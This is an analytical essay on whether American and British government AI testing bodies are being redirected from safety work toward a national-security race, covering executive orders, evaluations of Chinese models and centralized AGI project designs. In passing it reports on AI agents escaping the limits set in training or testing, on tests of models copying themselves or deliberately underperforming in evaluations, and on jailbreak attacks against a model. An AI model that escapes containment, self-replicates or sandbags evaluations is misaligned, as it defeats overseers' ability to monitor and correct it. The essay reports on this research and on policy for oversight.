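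Nye admires abstract models less than Adler does. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, he describes experts who devised elaborate plans for fighting a nuclear war from formulas and very little evidence. AI testers have more evidence, since they can run an AI model hundreds of times and count its failures. But they have never seen two states use such models against each other in a war.

In Nye's theory of learning, new knowledge gradually changes what a government thinks its interests are, and new policies follow. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, finds different degrees of learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship: the weapons' destructive power, problems of control, the spread of weapons to other states, the stability of the arms race, and the make-up of each side's deterrent forces. According to his 2011 article, the two governments began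 to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons to other states in the mid-1960s, but reached agreements on the stability of their own arms race only in the 1970s. That delay is discouraging for anyone who hopes that knowledge will quickly slow a race.

### Knowing without the motive or the authority to stop

In 1957 Robert Sprague, the deputy director of a civilian committee on the vulnerability of American nuclear forces, met General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. LeMay told him that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague replied that this was not national policy. According to Nye, LeMay answered, "It's my policy. That's what I'm going to do." Three years later his old command produced a war plan that would have dropped 2,164 megatons on the Soviet Union and China.

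LeMay knew more about his bombers than almost anyone, but that knowledge didn't make him cautious. Sprague understood the danger but had no power over the bombers. Nye concludes more broadly that different parts of a government learn different things at different speeds. The case for restraint holds only if the people who learn about the danger have power over the decision, or can at least influence someone who does.

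The American arrangements for AI don't guarantee this. According to the IAPS summary of Executive Order 14409, NIST advises on where to set the threshold for a covered frontier model, but it is not among the offices the NSA's director is to consult when deciding whether a particular model crosses it. The voluntary framework also gives testers no power to stop a release or a military purchase.

An official might accept every finding about loss of control, have full authority to slow down, and still go faster because she expects a rival country to race whatever she does. To change her mind, she would need evidence about the rival's intentions or an agreement she could verify, which better tests of her own country's models wouldn't provide.

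Supporters of the restraint view can accept these points and keep much of their case. Haas concedes that the distribution of power and domestic politics limit what experts can achieve. One contributor to his journal issue, G. John Ikenberry, found that experts on the postwar economy could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas replies that these pressures still leave states a good deal of room to choose, and that experts influence how leaders use it. The lack of motive and authority is also no reason to get rid of the experts, because a leader who wanted to hold back would need someone to explain the danger.

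Nye would add that motives can change suddenly. Governments often learn from crises. After the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war, Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew lessons about cooperation, and Kennedy soon gave the speech that prepared the way for test-ban talks. On this view, a government should keep experts to have good advice ready when a crisis makes leaders willing to listen. O'Brien's reserve corps would serve that purpose, although he proposes it for emergencies in general.

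The weak point in this reply is how long cooperation can take. Nye says more than two decades passed before the shared beliefs of American and Soviet officials led to formal cooperation. At that pace, governments that began testing frontier models in 2023 would not reach a formal agreement until after 2043.

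## The case for using state expertise to stay ahead

People who want the state to stay ahead worry that an agreement could take two decades to reach, which would be too late if a rival could build AGI within five years. They think a government with scarce AI expertise should use it to keep the country's lead, even if safety testers end up working for the intelligence agencies, because they see a rival's lead as the greater danger.

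### The argument in steps

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this view before attacking it. The argument below adds a premise about caution and a conclusion about government testers to those assumptions.

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country.
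3. A rival is racing to build AGI, or soon will be, and would use that advantage badly.
4. A country in the lead can afford to be careful, and a country that has fallen behind can't.
5. Therefore the government should use its AI expertise, including its testers, to stay ahead.

Premise 2 rests on the idea that AGI could do most or all work. Large numbers of AGI systems would then speed up economic growth and research, which would lead to military superiority. The usual fear behind premise 3 is that an authoritarian state would make its dominance permanent, abolish free elections and spread its methods of controlling people.

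Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show why racing looks rational on these assumptions. In their example, where only the ranking of the payoffs matters, two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

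Supporters can also argue that faster AI progress would bring cures and economic growth sooner. Research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, may depend on having powerful systems to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down could slow safety work too. If AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself in a rapid cycle, a small lead at that point could quickly become an enormous one.

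### From a call for a Manhattan Project to the Super Intelligence Force

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the essay reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI.

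Neither Congress nor the White House has announced such a programme. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched a year later, is a platform for science and technology challenges such as fusion energy and critical materials, according to the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). But the administration did adopt the language of a race, putting "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and calling it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

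On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that falling behind increases the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would make the country better able to deal with them. His argument is close to premise 4.

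Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Outside participants include David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. None of the people named in these reports comes from the US centre. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

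The group's work is more modest than its name suggests. Days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* explains that the new term keeps AI's existing legal definition for now. Under its charter, the Force will review the risks and how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements to the federal response under existing powers. It is not an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. Officials said industry would still have the main role in managing the risks.

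The Force has 120 days to report, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, although its work could continue after that or pass to a government agency. No report had appeared by early December 2026. By then AI companies had met officials to discuss the voluntary safety accord the companies signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January.

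The more immediate change is in who has authority. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that Clayton, the head of American intelligence, now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He is also running the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. One of the task force's purposes, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is to protect American leadership from foreign misuse of AI.

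None of this yet amounts to racing, which requires sacrificing some safety as well as wanting to be ahead. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton denies that he has to choose between the two, comparing AI with aviation and saying the country promoted flying and safety at the same time. The comparison works as long as the two goals don't conflict. When they do, someone has to decide whether to slow down, and Clayton has already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because other countries would carry on.

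### Designing a national project that could stop

A government that wants to stay ahead might eventually take over AGI development itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that this possibility is serious enough to plan for, but takes no position on whether it should happen. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A project that claimed most of the available computing power could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model, although people dispute whether the act would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

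Companies may also need the state's help to stop determined governments from stealing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. But she thinks a careless government project could damage national security more than leaving development with the companies would, and she proposes seven safety features.

1. Information escalation. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power used in training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a danger list. A model could escape or be stolen before its release, and new abilities can surprise even its developers.
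2. Pause protocols. The project would stop when risks passed a fixed threshold, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Teams would also have to show that the next stage was safe before starting it, since nobody may be able to reverse a loss of control.
3. Board oversight. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to block decisions such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions.
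4. Audit and risk monitoring. Internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
5. A geopolitics division. Its staff would track rivals' progress and write plans for emergencies, including the theft of a model, a military threat, or an attempt by someone inside the project to seize power.
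6. A verification project. Researchers would develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, possibly through controls built into AI chips, so that diplomacy remained possible.
7. An automated research plan. The board would limit how much authority AI systems had over AI research, and oversight would increase as they sped it up. The plan would also direct some of that research towards safety.

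Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints rather than just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can stay anonymous.

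Her design gives testers a large role, because the reports and pauses depend on tests that catch dangerous abilities early. She recommends reporting an ability well before it becomes serious enough to stop the project. The project's leaders would also keep checking whether they were on course to solve alignment, and would stop trying to build AGI quickly if they weren't.

But a government would most likely create such a project to beat a rival. A president who had promised to reach AGI before China would have to let a board of experts stop the work while China continued. Congress could make the board harder to ignore by giving it legal authority, but it could also take that authority away in a crisis.

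### Testing the premises

Critics of racing often accept premise 1, at least for the sake of argument, but the timing still matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. An agreement that took two decades might arrive by then. But expert estimates have quickly moved earlier since the survey, and many people now expect AGI within ten years.

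The idea of a decisive advantage is easier to dispute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI don't last and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a rival can copy an advance within months, a country gains little by giving up safety to get there first.

A supporter of staying ahead can reasonably reply that comparisons like this leave out unreleased models, which may be much further ahead. If AI begins to improve itself, even a lead of a few months could matter. And if a rival is closing the gap through theft, the government can help guard the models.

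Even so, a big technical lead might not bring domination. A superintelligence might be able to find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, but the political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argues that countermeasures could defeat even those efforts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing a race would be much less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage, since the losers could catch up.

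If premise 2 is true, a state that sees its rival approaching total dominance has a reason to attack first. The more power it expects the rival to gain, the stronger that reason becomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) for the risk of such an attack, and for the risk that whoever controlled AGI would misuse the power it brought.

The best answer is that nuclear deterrence would still make such an attack suicidal. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, even though it had good reason to expect a Soviet bomb and much less to fear from retaliation. But AI capability is harder to measure than a stock of missiles or planes. Two governments could both misjudge who was ahead, and either might act rashly in a crisis if it feared a sudden shift in the balance.

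Premise 3 depends on what China is doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warns the United States against provoking a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country's choices affect whether its rival races, and that deterrence and cooperation could discourage the rival from racing. They accept that racing may make sense if the rival is certain to race, but think that certainty is implausible.

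Suppose the danger of rushing lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 points to 2, and the reward when both countries race from 2 points to 1. A country then does better by refraining if its rival refrains (3 points instead of 2), and by racing if its rival races (1 point instead of nothing). Racing is no longer always the best choice, so the country has much to gain from knowing its rival's plans and reassuring the rival about its own.

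Supporters can answer that intentions change faster than capabilities. A government that waited for proof that China was racing might then need years to train staff and build data centres. This is a strong reason to prepare but a weak reason to skip safety tests now. Chinese officials can reason the same way when they hear an American president promise to keep the lead.

The argument for redirecting testers depends most on premise 4, that a country that is ahead can be cautious without losing its lead. For example, a country six months ahead could spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead, whereas a country level with its rival couldn't. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* even partly supports this premise by arguing that well-designed rules often don't slow innovation. If so, a leader could keep its safeguards without slowing down much, but it would also gain little by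 removing them. Much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation, so the claim may not hold for a rule that delays a frontier model by months.

A lead makes a country safer only if its government is willing to give up some of it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a country that races has a reason to avoid anything that slows its own work. Its government would be tempted to protect every month of its lead. If its AGI escaped control, having built it first would not protect the country.

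A government that meant to use its lead for caution would need people who could tell it when a model had become too dangerous to keep developing. If it moved its testers to building models or attacking foreign networks, it could lose the ability to recognize that danger just as the models became more powerful. So a government that wants to stay ahead for the reason Clayton gives should keep enough people on testing and give them the authority to make it slow down.

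## What has happened to the American and British testing bodies since 2023

By November 2026 the US centre was publishing very little, while the British institute still published regularly. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the British institute's funding at about eight times the US centre's, a wider gap than in Transformer's comparison. Both bodies started as civilian and have since moved closer to their countries' security agencies.

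### Early ties to the security agencies

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, said in March 2024 that its purpose was to reduce the risks of AI models. One early focus was watermarking, which would help people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

Security officials became involved while Biden was still president. In October 2024 he signed NSM-25, a memorandum on AI and national security. It made the centre the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested, and required the NSA, in coordination with the centre, to build classified tests of what models could do in a cyberattack. The next month the centre set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health.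 According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in the centre's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

The centre had good reason to invite them, because few people at a standards agency know enough about building nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. But those specialists can take what they learn back to their own agencies, so TRAINS belongs to the second grade of redirection, findings shared with security agencies. The sharing began before the Trump administration made winning an AI race its stated goal, so that goal can't explain it.

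### The first renaming

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, though the centre itself was about to specialise in national security. He said it would now "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI systems secure.

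Those two tasks conflict whenever an evaluation finds an embarrassing fault in an American product. The Atomic Energy Commission faced the same conflict with nuclear power. The US centre also gained the diplomatic task of representing the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task has little to do with either weapons or finding out whether a model is dangerous.

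Much of the old work continued. Nextgov reported that the centre would still write guidance, test models and make voluntary agreements with developers, and would help other departments choose sound evaluation methods. Loss of control was not on the centre's list of priority risks. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift across federal policy, from safety (such as aligning AI with human values) to security (such as protecting AI from cyberattacks).

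The American body's mission changed when it was renamed in 2025, which is the first grade of redirection. Its staff still worked for a standards agency, and no security agency gained authority over them.

### Measuring Chinese models

Of all the centre's work, its evaluations of Chinese models look most like keeping score in a race. The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 compared V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The testers ran DeepSeek's models on machines they controlled, so the results apply to the models and not to the online service DeepSeek sells.

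NIST announced that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Adoption measures commercial success, not safety. The evaluation also called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, and counted censorship among the risks they posed.

Later evaluations are more restrained and more informative. In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) gives the formula behind its single capability level. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model gets the question right is

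p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model therefore has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the right and wrong answers, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

On the published scale, a model with a 200-point lead has three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 13 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

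The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of two months. Much of the difference between the two estimates came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which use questions that developers can't see in advance. On a public set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, the centre's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

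CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, which counts against the suspicion that it picked tests it expected a Chinese model to fail. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. An office that only wanted to advertise American AI would have had little reason to publish that. However, the eight-month figure covers only released models.

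CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also includes some findings favorable to the Chinese rival. The testers tried to hijack the model with 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. They judged that at its release it was probably the most capable of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model that was six months old, but its cyber skills were closer to the American frontier, matching those of Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6. In ExploitBench, one of the tests, a model starts with a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that the centre used to check its safeguards.

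This tells a bank's security team that a free model will help write browser attacks for anyone who avoids sounding like a criminal, and it tells an official who fears China that the gap in cyber skills might be four months. The centre was both measuring danger and comparing the two countries, and the published reports don't show which purpose mattered more to the people who ordered them. The reports show that the centre's mission had changed, but not that it helped anyone to attack. An intelligence agency that wanted to study these models could download them itself.

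### A dismissed director and three new agreements

In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

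At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official described the invitation to the news site The Information in October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If the account is right, the White House began to take over the centre before any executive order mentioned testing.

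The dismissal does not clearly fit any of the grades of redirection. If the officials were right about the motive, it arose from a quarrel with one American company and had nothing to do with China. But it showed that the centre had no protection from politics, and a director who had watched it happen might hesitate to report bad news about a favoured company's model.

The centre continued to expand its work with developers, announcing agreements on 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release as well as joint research. NIST described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Part of the purpose of giving the centre unreleased models was now to keep the government informed about international AI competition.

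The provision for classified testing matters more to whether safety expertise is redirected toward national security. It lets people from security agencies use questions that they couldn't show to a civilian laboratory, and the results may stay secret. This extends the link with security agencies that TRAINS created in 2024. But the public descriptions of the agreements say only that such tests may happen, not which agencies have run them or what they did with the results.

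The centre also had projects that spring with no obvious military use. It worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, and it helped the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, work out how to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The centre soon removed the May announcement. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told it to do so while they finished an executive order.

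### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, and the White House published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. NIST is one of several offices they consult.
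2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

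Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that these provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or the government defines covered models too narrowly.

The order's testing process covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. The centre's work on biology and chemistry therefore stayed outside the NSA's new authority.

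Much of the rest of the order concerns cyber defence. The Treasury, advised by the NSA and CISA, was to set up a clearinghouse where government and companies could find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA was to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order is less specific about what agencies may do with the models they receive. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and use, but the order leaves the details of those conditions to the voluntary framework. It doesn't forbid an agency from using a model for work other than safety testing, such as the NSA's offensive operations.

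At least for cyber testing, Trump's order is close enough to count as the third grade of redirection, in which authority moves to a security agency. Strictly, the order took nothing from the centre, which had never had the power to designate a model. Trump created that power and gave it to the NSA's director. But a month earlier the centre had been the developers' main contact for testing, and some officials thought the order told a new group to do what the centre was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal. A developer with a strong hacking model now has to care most about what the NSA thinks of it.

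### The national-security memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and its language is much closer to that of a race. The administration promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and get the most advanced models to national-security staff without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

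The memorandum goes to 15 officials, but not to the commerce secretary. The Wall Street Journal noted that a section on AI threats left out the centre. The rest of the memorandum doesn't mention the centre either, and none of it mentions NIST. It gives several jobs that resemble the centre's work to other people.

- The NSA's director, acting for the defense secretary, and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security by early October, at suitable levels of secrecy.
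- The NSA's AI Security Center and the Defense, Energy and intelligence chiefs were to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These could include joint exercises in which testers play the attacker.
- The director of national intelligence was to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technology, which overlaps with the centre's reports on Chinese models.
- Several officials were to plan more secure computing facilities and a test range for national-security uses of AI.

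The memorandum also replaced NSM-25, in which Biden had told the NSA in 2024 to build its cyber tests with the centre. In the 2026 memorandum, Trump told the NSA to help write the testing methods and gave the centre no part in the work.

The memorandum may leave out the centre simply because it covers the government's own military and intelligence systems, while the centre tests commercial models. This explains the omission fairly well for testing standards, but less well for partnerships with AI companies, because dealing with those companies was supposed to be the centre's speciality.

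The memorandum requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines control as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It also directs agencies to prioritise research on those qualities, so it does not openly trade safety for speed either. Another provision is for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national-security problems. O'Brien had asked for a reserve corps three days earlier.

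One clause could reduce safety. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The armed forces have good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off their equipment during a war. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model would have to wait for permission to correct it.

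By this point the US government had an open policy of using AI to get ahead of its rivals. It had assigned this work to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and had assigned none of it to the testing centre.

### The halt to public reports

The following week the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the executive order. The sources said the centre was still testing models internally and working with other agencies, but that the loss of its public work had put its future in doubt.

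The same sources described a struggle inside the administration. The order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over the process. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre, while David Sacks, then a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would delay new models. A fight over who controls testing explains the halt at least as well as a plan to use the centre's findings against China does.

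The halt was not complete. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but includes a share valuation from 17 July, so it came out more than a month after the Journal's story. Officials may have lifted the halt or applied it loosely, or they may have still allowed reports on Chinese models. An exception for Chinese models would be worse for public understanding, because Americans would read about the weaknesses of foreign models and hear little about those of the models they mostly use. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right, but in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had started asking why.

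The voluntary framework for testing covered models was due by 1 August. The White House finalised it that month but hadn't released it by 10 September, as CBS News reported. The security reason for classifying the benchmark applies to much less of the framework, which describes how companies and agencies should work together. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell which agency would receive a model, how long it could keep a copy or what role the centre had.

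A halt to publication makes every grade of redirection harder to detect, but it isn't itself a grade, because it doesn't move anyone's expertise to a new purpose.

### A new name and a move towards the White House

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, is much less informative than the first. It followed Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", as did the renaming of the NSA's AI Security Center to the Super Intelligence Security Center. Neither of these name changes shows that anyone's work changed.

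The reports about who supervises the centre matter more. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. According to CNA, the centre has a role in the framework for testing frontier models, so the administration had not shut it out completely. Four weeks later two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

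If these reports are true, authority over the testers has moved, but not clearly to a security agency. Kratsios runs a science office. The cyber director's office is closer to the security establishment, and by late 2026 Clayton was its temporary head. If the plan went ahead as described, some of the government's senior AI testers could now answer to the country's intelligence chief. Nobody has confirmed this. The Associated Press did not name the White House office, and its sources on this point were all anonymous.

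Critics quoted by the Associated Press were more worried about politics and secrecy than about military use. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, said the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked what would be left for the government's testers to do if AI companies set up their own testing teams and hired outside evaluators.

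His question became more pressing on 3 December, when officials met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, besides the monitoring teams and auditors, the companies promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. None of the milestones in that account gave government testers anything to do, and a testing centre can lose its purpose through neglect even if nobody turns it towards a race.

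The centre did produce at least one important piece of safety work that autumn, jointly with the NSA. In October the two bodies and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape the limits set for them during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the advice covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, notify the government, and confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. The practices draw partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests.

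This work addresses loss of control, the risk missing from the centre's 2025 list. It also shows that cooperation with an intelligence agency can produce something that every developer, including a foreign one, can read and use. The NSA's help in writing it counts against treating contact with the agency as proof of racing.

### The British institute

Britain's institute has closer personal ties to the intelligence agencies than the American centre appears to have, and it has remained more open. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its change of name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. It would now focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office, and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security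 Centre.

These changes fit the first two grades. The third is harder to judge because in Britain people moved in the opposite direction: former intelligence staff, including the interim director, joined the institute. It remained part of DSIT, a civilian department, and no British official has a power like the NSA director's to decide which models cross a classified threshold. A director from GCHQ could still bring the agency's priorities to the institute without any change to its formal structure.

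The institute's work on loss of control seems to have grown since the renaming. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers and whether they would deliberately do badly in an evaluation. Narrowing the institute's mission therefore mainly reduced its work on social harms. That is a loss to people who worry about biased software, but it is not the change one would expect from a body preparing for a national-security race.

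The British institute also continues to publish, including the Zero Energy results in December 2026. CAISI, the US centre, says it used Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, to run its agent tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A testing method that one government publishes can help another government compare itself with China, whatever the publisher intended.

The comparison suggests that security ties do not necessarily lead to secrecy. British testers work beside people from GCHQ and publish often, whereas the American centre sits in a standards agency and has mostly stopped publishing. How much each body publishes seems to depend more on what ministers and White House officials allow. A future British government could therefore stop its institute from publishing as easily as American officials stopped theirs.

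### Which grades the evidence reaches

The table sorts the main changes by grade and by the quality of the evidence.

| Date | Change | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US centre sets up TRAINS with security agencies | 2: shared findings | Official statements |
| February 2025 | British institute drops bias and adds security partners | 1 and 2 | Official statements |
| June 2025 | US centre's first renaming | 1: changed mission | Official statements |
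| September 2025 to July 2026 | US centre publishes comparisons with Chinese models | 1 | The centre's own reports |
| May 2026 | New US agreements allow classified testing | 2, if agencies use it | Official statement |
| June 2026 | NSA's director gets to decide which models are covered | 3: moved authority, for cyber only | Text of the order |
| June 2026 | NSA and intelligence chiefs get related testing work | 3, in part | Text of the memorandum |
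| June 2026 | US centre told to halt public reports | None | Unnamed sources; the Associated Press later reported that publication had stopped |
| October and November 2026 | US testers told to answer to the White House | 3 at most | Unnamed sources |

There is no public evidence that either testing body belongs in the fourth grade, which is active use for military advantage or a national project. The nearest case is the NSA's reported use of Claude Mythos Preview, but it was Anthropic's engineers, not the US centre, who reportedly helped with that.

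NIST has joined the Genesis Mission, a national AI project, but its model testers are not involved. NIST (2026) said in August that it would carry out two of its efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. The testers could become involved later, because the June memorandum directs the Department of Energy to use the mission to develop national-security applications of AI. Even then, their work would reach the fourth grade only if the mission became a project to build AGI or started producing military tools.

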